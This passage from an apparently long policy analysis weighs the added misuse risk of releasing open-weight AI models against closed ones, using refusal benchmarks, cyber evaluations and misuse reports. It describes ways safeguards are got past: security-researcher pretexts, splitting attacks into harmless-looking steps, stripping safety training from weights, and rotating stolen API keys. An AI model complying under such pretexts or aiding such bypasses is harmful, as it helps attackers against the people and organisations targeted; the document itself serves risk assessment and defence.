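Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. The gap between step 17 and step 28.5 is therefore a gap in capability, and it does not show that a misuser with an ordinary account would get further with a closed model than with Kimi K3. The institutes call the results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3.

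In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on the same exploit-building benchmark, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent with its system-level safeguards off. If we treat these scores as rough values of q, GPT-5.5 is the better tool only if the misuser eventually gets past its safeguards on more than about 53 per cent of the tasks (21.4 ÷ 40.7). The scores include credit for partial progress, so they are not really probabilities, but the calculation shows that a large lead in ability can disappear if safeguards hold even half the time.

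For GLM-5.2, q alone is a fair guide to the value. CAISI checked for refusals on ten exploit-building tasks of up to 300 turns each, and the model never refused, even with its safety training intact. It did refuse most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose.

The evidence from biology seems to support Reading A less. In the same assessment, US closed models with their public safeguards on complied with sensitive biological questions less often than GLM-5.2, with and without a published jailbreak. CAISI measured how willing the models were to answer and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The finding is therefore evidence about r in the model, but only weak evidence about q. Where closed models refuse more, misusers get less help from them, so an open-weight model of the same ability adds more. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag for hacking cannot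 be applied to other fields.

### Have newer tests changed the picture?

Tests since August 2026 show open-weight models improving quickly, though the gap with closed models depends heavily on the kind of task. Vals built two simulated corporate networks and had several models try to break in. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report based on WIRED's coverage, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21.

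OpenAI offers GPT-6 Sol Daybreak only through a restricted programme, so most people who want to misuse a model cannot get it. For them, the alternative to DeepSeek is the best closed model available to ordinary customers, with its safeguards on. If that model completed fewer of the objectives for someone with bad intentions than DeepSeek's 73 per cent, DeepSeek would be the better tool, even though it came second in the test.

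An open-weight model came first in a test by A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security tools. The company planted flaws in newly built web applications and measured how many each model found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent in every run. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent per run, and the other closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did worse. The test included no Anthropic models, and all the models worked inside A Security's own system of four agents, so the ranking might change in other software. But if the ranking is right for this kind of work, Reading A fails there even if closed agents never refuse, because the open-weight model is better.

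Results differ for longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular's earlier *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributed closed models' remaining lead mostly to reliability. Open-weight models seemed to have enough security knowledge but were worse at keeping a long operation on course and recovering from setbacks.

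Closed models have also improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two OpenAI models that took over a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not planted a route into this network. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI had again disabled the cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had no security team to respond to the intrusion, and that a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

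Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many cyber benchmarks into one index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matches the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also reports that the average lag on its index of general ability has been four months since January 2026. Since these indexes and AISI's study use different tests, the figures do not show that the cyber gap has widened since July. They suggest that open-weight models still trail overall, even if they lead on some tasks. An assessment of a release therefore needs to use the gap for the misuse in question, since an average over many benchmarks can hide a task on which the open-weight model is ahead.

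### Would misusers know about the weak agent and use it?

Even a closed agent that is more capable and refuses weakly makes an open-weight model redundant only for people who would actually use it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined a closely related question. Several AI companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their own protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The companies' reasoning is that this would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For misuse by people with bad intentions, Williams and colleagues found that the reasoning needs three conditions, even if the models are equally capable:

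- Misusers know about the competitor's weakly protected model.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

The brief calls the conditions on knowledge and switching "questionable" and the condition on combining models "unlikely". It does not claim the list is complete.

The brief's conditions also apply to Reading A, because both cases add a second source of help for misusers to a world that already has one. In the brief, a company weakens its model's protections when a competitor's model is already a source of help. In Reading A, a developer publishes weights when a weak closed agent is already available. The new source is harmless only if everyone who would misuse it could and would have got the same help from the existing one. However, a developer cannot recall published weights, whereas a company can restore its protections later.

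The added risk also depends on which models misusers know about. Misusers do not read refusal benchmarks, and Williams and colleagues point out that they might use a well-known model instead of the one most willing to help. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all misusers know about the closed agent with a refusal rate of 0.8 and the other half know only the one with a rate of 0.98. If they all hear about the new open-weight model, it adds nothing for the first half and 0.34 for the second, an average of 0.17. The publicity around a release could increase misuse even if the model is no better than one already available.

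Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. This is some evidence for Reading A, but the record is skewed because closed developers can see what their customers do and publish reports on the abuse they find, while nobody collects such records for models running on criminals' own hardware. One of RUSI's examples is a Cambodia-based scam network that used ChatGPT until OpenAI disrupted it. The scammers evidently got useful help from a closed model, but n was limited because OpenAI cut them off.

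The condition on switching needs more care, because Reading A reverses the direction of the switch in Williams and colleagues' scenario. They warn that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively hard, since open models can require more computing power and technical work. In their scenario, this makes the existing weak model less accessible and so increases the risk. In Reading A, the open-weight model is the new arrival, so any difficulty in running it reduces what the release adds. The difficulties that count against Reading A are those of using the closed agent: opening an account, paying in a traceable way, rewording refused requests and replacing accounts after a ban.

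The open-weight models are also cheaper. In AISI's July study, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text by which providers bill. AISI also compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI based the open-weight figures on the developers' advertised prices, so someone who runs the models elsewhere may pay more or less.

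In the later tests, DeepSeek cost less to use than closed models, but not every open-weight model did. An attempt in Vals's test cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, according to Mediafax. In A Security's test, each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek and between $9.54 and $31.85 with the closed models. With GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, each cost $10.49, slightly more than with the cheapest closed model.

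Low prices can partly make up for lower ability. For the price of one run with Opus, a misuser could pay for about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. More runs help only if some failures are due to chance, and Kimi K3's results suggest that they can be. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. If one in ten is its true success rate and the runs are independent, ten runs would give it a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single run with either of those closed models. Ten attempts are too few to be confident about that rate. Repeated attempts are also less useful against a real company, where a failed intrusion may alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

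An open-weight model could add something for a small-time criminal who needs many cheap attempts against poorly defended targets, even if a closed agent would do the same work. A well-funded group attacking one well-defended company cares more about reliability than about a difference of $80 a run, so Reading A is more plausible for that group, as long as it can keep its accounts with closed-model providers.

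### What if misusers use both?

In the best-available-tool model, a misuser chooses one tool and stays with it. In reality, the same person could ask a closed agent first and turn to an open-weight model if the agent refuses.

This matters even if the open-weight model can do nothing that the closed agent cannot. In the first example, the closed agent can do 60 of 100 harmful tasks, and the open-weight model can do 40 of those 60. Over five attempts, the closed agent complies with about 67 per cent of the tasks it can do, so on its own it completes 40. A misuser with both tools completes all 40 of the open-weight model's tasks and about 13 (67 per cent) of the 20 that only the closed agent can do, for a total of 53. The release therefore adds 13 tasks in 100, compared with zero under the simpler model.

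With abilities nested in this way, the general formula is

marginal risk = q of the open-weight model × rⁿ

The release adds the tasks that the open-weight model can do and that the closed agent would have kept refusing. It adds more if the open-weight model can also do some tasks that the closed agent cannot. Under the formula, the marginal risk is close to zero only when the closed agent's refusals almost always fail eventually or the open-weight model can do almost nothing. Reading A can still support the conclusion that a release adds little, but the claim that it adds nothing requires closed agents to have practically no effective refusals.

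Trying both tools can be cheap. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a practitioner's blog post, scores DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.1 as a pair by keeping the better result on each test scenario. The post defends the doubled budget by noting that a full round cost $3.57 with DeepSeek and $129.24 with Claude Opus 4.7.

A malicious user can also split a task between models. A strong closed agent could do the difficult but harmless-looking parts, such as writing a program to move files between machines, while an open-weight model did the parts the closed agent would refuse. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work by Jones and colleagues on misusing combinations of safe models as a reason to expect this. The added risk then depends on how well the two models' strengths complement each other, and testing each model on its own could miss it completely.

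Closed models can sometimes divide up and complete a harmful task without an open-weight model. Ding and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet often completed harmful jobs when GPT-5, another closed model, had broken them into small steps. If two closed models can already do the whole job between them, that ability raises the baseline. The open-weight model then adds something only on the pieces that closed agents still refuse when they see them in isolation. An evaluator could measure this addition by giving testers the closed agents first, and then the closed agents together with the new open-weight model.

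### When is the best alternative another open-weight model?

The existing tools also include older open-weight models, which NTIA's third condition covers. Suppose an older open-weight model without refusals is already in circulation and can do 35 per cent of the tasks in the example. When the closed agent's refusal rate rises to 0.98, the agent's value still falls to 0.06, but the older model is now the best alternative to the new one. For a misuser who picks a single tool, the new model therefore adds 0.05 instead of 0.34.

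For Kimi K3, the older model was GLM-5.2, which UK AISI and CAISI describe as the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the exploit-building benchmark, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, and on average reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11. These differences are much smaller than the difference between using Kimi K3 and having no AI help, which is a good argument for Reading A. But averages may understate the change. An intruder who gets halfway into a network may come away with nothing, and Kimi K3 could sometimes finish the attack, at least against a small and weakly defended network.

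This version of the argument does not depend on closed agents refusing weakly. GLM-5.2 remains available however well Anthropic or OpenAI protect their own models. A developer who makes this argument therefore has to compare the new model with the best existing open-weight model, with refusals removed from both.

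## What does removable safety training change?

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a very large amount of text. Later safety training teaches it to decline some of the requests it could carry out, but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can therefore suppress the refusals by training the model a little further or by editing the weights directly. A refusal rate measured on the model as shipped shows how often it will refuse ordinary users, but gives little evidence of what a determined misuser can get from it.

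### How reliably do refusals come off?

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing, they searched for the settings that made the model's answers most harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. They excluded any result where the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 under at least one modification. In a smaller trial, size gave no protection. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, and its 8-billion-parameter relative reached 0.83.

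A single attempt to remove safety training doesn't always work. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a simple edit that cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero in a Qwen model and from 57.5 per cent to zero in an OLMo model, but only from 90 per cent to 47.5 in a Llama model. On the measures the study checked, the models understood moral questions as well as before. But Hossain and colleagues also tested Llama models, and at least one method worked on each of them, so a misuser whose first method fails can try another.

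Deeper safety training seems to delay the loss of refusals. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies character training, which teaches a model a written set of rules as part of its character. The researchers rewarded character-trained models and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model without that training, for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. Halfway through, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the disguised requests, compared with 82 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. By the end, the rates were about the same. The character-trained models had mostly learned to argue that their rules didn't apply, and reminding them of the rules did not restore the refusals.

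Some agents refuse misuse so rarely that removing their safety training would make practically no difference. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate a phone, found that four open-weight agents never refused misuse tasks, and that the much larger Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2 per cent of them at the first step.

### Intact and stripped models side by side

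In a pilot in the summer of 2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 text responses from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list. Each test consisted of one prompt and one answer, with no jailbreak or second try.

When testers made the same requests under different framings, the models complied 17 per cent of the time if the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent if the user claimed to be a researcher. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of all responses, and in another 15 per cent they warned about the danger but still supplied the content. Roughly a third of responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

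Third parties had stripped the safety training from two of the 27 models and posted them on mainstream download sites. One complied with 89 per cent of requests and the other with 100 per cent. Among the intact models, Tech Against Terrorism ranked Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. These rankings suggest that a careful open-weight developer does as well as a careful closed one while the safety training remains in place. But a misuser can turn Falcon3 into something like the two stripped models, and cannot do that to Claude without going through Anthropic's servers.

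The pilot tested only two models, in chat without tools, and a model that complies with everything may still give bad answers. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason not to apply the pilot's percentages to agents. Seven open-weight models refused between 73 and nearly 100 per cent of AgentHarm's harmful behaviours in plain conversation. Across the models, refusals fell when tools were available and fell again when the model had to act through them. If intact agents already refuse less than intact chatbots, there are fewer refusals to remove, and the jump to 89 or 100 per cent probably overstates the effect of stripping safety training from agents.

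### When does removal matter most?

The more often a closed agent refuses, the more a misuser gains from an open-weight agent whose safety training has been removed. The refusal rates that Song and Qi measured for single requests give a rough scale for this gain. If the open-weight agent were exactly as capable as each closed agent they tested and refused nothing, it would open up at most 5 more tasks in 100 for someone who can use Gemini-3-Flash, 62 for someone limited to GPT-5.2, and 100 for someone limited to Claude Haiku 4.5. These are upper limits because all three closed agents eventually complied when a user kept pressing.

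So, as Reading A implies, it matters less that open-weight models' refusals can be removed, but only while closed agents' refusals stay weak. The results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest agents in *SEAM* suggest that some closed agents are already getting more careful.

Removing safety training may also matter more as open-weight models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. A large model that stops refusing may have much more dangerous capability to offer than a small one.

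### Can people change closed models too?

Misusers can get around some refusals without access to a model's weights. A customer of any closed service can try the research pretext used in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. If the pilot's totals include the two stripped models, and every model received an equal share of the prompts, the other 25 complied about 11 per cent of the time with a stated harmful purpose and 38 per cent with the pretext. The higher rate is still far below 89 per cent, although a real user could try more than once.

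The stronger version of the objection is about paid fine-tuning. Some developers of closed models let customers train a private copy of a hosted model on their own data, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this can override the model's guardrails. A misuser could then use something close to a closed model without its safety training, which would perhaps be more capable than any open-weight model.

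But the provider still runs the altered copy, so it can screen the training data, monitor what the customer does with the model and shut it down. Screening is fallible, since attackers can write training data that looks harmless, but it is still an obstacle. Hossain and colleagues similarly distinguish between defences that developers build in before release, defences that act during fine-tuning, and repairs made afterwards. Only the first kind helps once weights have been downloaded, because no provider is there to apply the other two.

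If a misuser could realistically get a harmful version of a closed model through a public fine-tuning service, that version belongs in the baseline and reduces the risk that an open-weight release adds. If the provider would catch most attempts, the baseline should reflect that too. Removing refusals from a closed model should not be treated as equivalent to removing them from an open-weight one, because the misuser still depends on the provider to keep serving the closed model, but needs only a copy of the weights for the open one.

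### Does stripping damage the model?

Removing safety training can also damage a model's general ability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability and maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model in that state may agree to every request without being able to help, so counting refusals alone can exaggerate the danger of a model without its safety training.

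Their main result is less reassuring because it holds with the limit in place. In the earlier invented example, the open-weight model could do 40 per cent of the tasks. If removing its safety training reduces its ability by a tenth, it can do 36 per cent. Compared with a closed agent that refuses each of five attempts 98 per cent of the time, it still adds about 0.30 to the misuser's chance of success. If the closed agent refuses only 80 per cent of the time, the same loss makes the open-weight model less useful to the misuser than the closed agent. The loss of ability therefore matters most in cases where removing the safety training gained the misuser little.

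The more serious doubt is that a general knowledge test may miss the damage that matters to an agent. Small losses in reliability compound over a long task. If one error is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 74 per cent of 30-step jobs, while one that manages 98 per cent finishes only 55 per cent. According to Irregular, open-weight models already seem to trail in long attacks mainly because of reliability. A stripped model could look unharmed on exam questions and still be noticeably worse at breaking into a network. Checking for this requires running the stripped model on long tasks.

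### Most users never strip a model

Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Ordinary users don't modify weights, but that matters less than it seems to, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and post the modified model for everyone else.

People already remove safety training on a large scale. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss. These counts don't measure how many people use the models for harm, and plenty of people want an uncensored model to write fiction or because needless refusals irritate them. But people who don't know how to remove a model's safety training can download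 a version with it already removed.

Hardware is a better obstacle, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. That would change for a given model if someone hosted a copy with its safety training removed and sold access to it. The seller would be a new provider and might have no interest in screening users.

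Some users also weaken safeguards without meaning to. Hossain and colleagues found that even training on harmless data made models respond somewhat less safely to harmful requests. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service may end up with a less safe model than the one it downloaded. This is more a matter of accidents than misuse, but it is another reason a model's refusal rate at release may not match that of the versions people run.

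### Which protections survive modification?

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals, or the absence of dangerous abilities, hard to undo. It has worked poorly so far. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such methods to three models and found none that withstood the full set of modifications while leaving the model useful. Two of the methods cut the Llama models' general ability scores from around 40 per cent to below 10, and the models still gave harmful answers after modification. One well-tuned defence did cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, so such methods may stop a half-hearted attempt at tampering.

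Independent tests also tend to find these defences weaker than their developers claim. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that developers often report resistance to hostile training on thousands of examples or more, while the best result independent testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps.

Filtering happens earlier, with the developer removing dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of keywords to remove text related to biological threats. In one version, a classifier then checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version, without the classifier, removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on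 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times better than methods applied after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability.

That much training is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, if suitable training data were available. They also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins and barely affected predictions for other proteins. Further training on the missing families restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, from a trivial amount for the smallest model to about $80 for the largest.

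How well filtering holds up may therefore depend more on access to the missing data than on computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the fairly harmless research dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous dataset would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how good such a dataset would have to be to undo filtering. Filtering adds little more than a delay if the missing material is easy to collect, but if the material is scarce or takes an expert to write, filtering could stop many people who could easily remove a refusal.

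The newest approach adds suppression to filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It filtered medical documents out of the pretraining text and then, every 50 steps, trained the model in reverse on some of those documents to make it worse at predicting them. At about 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, while a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. Suppression multiplied the text needed by about 20 at this size and by three in the smallest model, which is encouraging for larger models.

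But 2.09 million tokens is still only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining text. The figure also isn't directly comparable to O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, because they tested whether models could answer biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted text. Nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier model.

Filtering has a further weakness for agents. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if an agent looked it up. An additional safeguard made this harder, but none of their models resisted further training combined with supplied information. They add that a person who can find the material with a search tool may not need the model. That argument is reasonable for isolated facts but weaker for an agent that can find many documents and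 act on them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that no one has directly tested how much a lack of background knowledge limits a large model that can search.

Filtering also does nothing to preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, and fails for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. In the earlier model, filtering lowers q (ability), while stripping sets r (refusal) to zero. Lowering q protects against some biological misuse, but much less against the fraud and harassment tasks in AgentHarm, which require ordinary skills that no developer would want to remove. Hacking is in between, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

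### What should evaluators compare?

If safety training can be removed and built-in protections only partly last, an evaluator should compare the modified open-weight model with the closed model in the form a misuser can access. For the open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend assessing what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, since the model as released is only a starting point. Testing a model after deliberately modifying it this way is called worst-case testing. For an agent, it should include the tools and search access that a misuser would add.

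To measure the marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model, testers should compare it with a closed model that has its public safeguards on. They should be allowed to use the tricks a real misuser would try against those safeguards.

| Open-weight model | Closed model | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | Public version, asked once | How the two treat a casual user |
| As shipped | Safeguards switched off | A gap in ability, if the open-weight model doesn't refuse |
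| Stripped | Public version, asked once | Too large an added risk, if the closed model gives way to persistence |
| Stripped | Public version, with pretexts and repeated attempts allowed and bans enforced | What the release adds for a determined misuser |

Comparisons between open-weight and closed models should assume the same skill and effort from the attacker. A novice who downloads a model with its safety training already removed should be compared with a novice who has an ordinary account on a closed model and a pretext copied from someone else. A skilled team that can retrain an open-weight model should be compared with the same team using several closed accounts and, where one is available, a fine-tuning service. Comparing an expert's best work on the open-weight model with a single simple request to the closed one would make almost any release look dangerous.

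## What changes because a release cannot be withdrawn?

A refusal benchmark records a model's behavior on the day of the test and usually covers only the model's own refusals. When a closed agent complies with a harmful request, its developer can still respond. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists the main options: updating the safety filters, revoking access, monitoring use, and shutting the model down. The developer can also train the model to refuse next time. Developers of open-weight models lose all these options for any copy already downloaded.

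Each response changes a different part of the earlier formula for a tool's value to a misuser, q × (1 − rⁿ). Banning an account lowers n, the number of attempts. A new classifier or more safety training raises r, the chance of a refusal. Suspending the model reduces its value to zero. For a stripped model on someone's own computer, r stays at zero and n has no limit.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a closed developer using these powers. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude Code to break into organisations. The group targeted about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.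 People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it.

The attackers got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms running defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Ding and colleagues found the same weakness when GPT-5 divided work for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

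Some of the damage was done before Anthropic noticed. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had handed lasting access to other teams once they had collected what they wanted. Banning an account does not retrieve stolen data or shut out an intruder who already has a password. In these cases, the closed agent had given the attackers real help, as assumed in Reading A.

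Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. We don't know how many break-ins the bans prevented, because Anthropic does not report how many attacks were still in progress or how long the campaign had been running. The notifications may have mattered as much as the bans, since an organisation that knows about an intruder can change its passwords and look for hidden accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would not have seen the attacks and so could not have notified anyone.

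The attackers also kept their software after the bans. It relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so they could presumably have connected it to another model. If a downloadable model had been equally good at the work, losing Claude would have delayed them only briefly. An open-weight release can therefore make a closed provider's later bans less effective, even if it gives misusers nothing new at first.

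### How long does misuse last before a ban?

Misuse of a closed model through stolen credentials can last for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. An API key is a credential that lets software use someone's paid account. In a separate case, a lone French-speaking activist ran a campaign against European political groups for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked.

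Stolen keys weaken bans because the provider cuts off the victim's key while the attacker switches to another. For an attacker with many keys, n may be very large.

Providers can sometimes intervene earlier in propaganda campaigns, because the people running them use the model to prepare material before publishing it. One commercial network used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in roughly 20 languages. Anthropic removed the account before the network had built a real audience. But it found another operation only after a tip from outside investigators, when the operation was already broadcasting daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also cannot directly observe a campaign once its content has left Claude.

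Reports like these come from the company whose safeguards are in question, and they cover only the misuse it found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. It included only accounts with enough information to study, so the total number of bans was higher. Even a complete count of bans would not show what share of malicious accounts Anthropic catches. The 832 accounts would be 89 per cent of the total if Anthropic had missed 100 similar ones, but less than 8 per cent if it had missed 10,000.

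Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 per cent in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Monitoring and bans still belong in the closed baseline, but an assessor should not assume that they work perfectly. Testers could estimate how well they work by running mock campaigns from ordinary accounts, without warning the provider's monitoring team, and recording how long each account stayed active.

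### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A provider can also withdraw a whole model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

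The government imposed the restrictions after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then, it had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99 per cent of the time but raises more false alarms during routine coding.

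The case shows that a closed developer can withdraw a model from all its customers almost immediately, repair a safeguard and restore access. A government can force it to do so. Neither the developer nor the government could have recalled downloaded copies of an open-weight model with the same problem.

The episode does not show that monitoring works, because the bypass came from researchers and Anthropic had not found anyone using it to cause harm. Nor does it show that the suspension prevented any harm. All eight of the other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the open-weight developer Moonshot AI. A misuser who wanted that help could have got it elsewhere throughout the suspension. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, since it thought the order was unjustified, but the finding illustrates that withdrawing a tool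 makes little difference if an equally useful one is still available.

The suspension would have mattered a great deal if a more serious bypass had exposed abilities that no other public model had. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. It therefore relies partly on catching attacks quickly, and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Repairs to a closed model may fail again, so they do not guarantee that the model stays safe.

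### The comparison over a year

Since a closed model's safeguards can change while published weights stay in circulation, marginal risk should be added up over time:

total marginal risk = sum over all months of (best value with the release − best value without it)

In the earlier invented example, the release added nothing while the closed agent refused weakly, and 0.34 after its developer improved the safeguards. Now suppose that the closed agent is weak for three months and its developer then fixes it. Over the first year, the release adds

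3 × 0 + 9 × 0.34 = 3.1 units

If one misuser tries one new harmful task each month, each unit is one extra task completed. An assessor who compared the two models only on release day would have recorded zero units.

The result depends on what else happens during the year. Each row of the table changes one thing about the example.

| What happens during the year | Calculation | Added by the release |
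|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes the closed agent after 3 months | 9 × 0.34 | 3.1 |
| The developer never fixes it | 12 × 0 | 0 |
| The developer fixes it after 3 months, but a new jailbreak undoes the fix for 2 months | 7 × 0.34 | 2.4 |
| As in the first row, but an older open-weight model that can do 35 per cent of the tasks is already in circulation | 9 × 0.05 | 0.5 |
| As in the first row, but a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model after 6 months | 3 × 0.34 | 1.0 |
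| As in the first row, but the rival publishes after 2 months | 12 × 0 | 0 |

A test on release day would give zero in every row. To tell the rows apart, an assessor has to forecast how closed safeguards and other open-weight models will develop. These forecasts will often be wrong, but leaving them out means assuming that nothing will change for a year.

These figures assume a misuser picks the single best tool. Someone who can use both gains 0.13 a month from the start and 0.36 a month after the fix, for a total of about 3.6 over the year. If closed agents stay weak, that misuser still gains about 1.6, so the second row's zero applies only to people who use one tool.

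### Will someone else release a similar model anyway?

The strongest reply to the argument from irreversibility, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that if another developer will soon publish an equally capable model, withholding this one only delays the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely releases a similar one after minimal evaluation.

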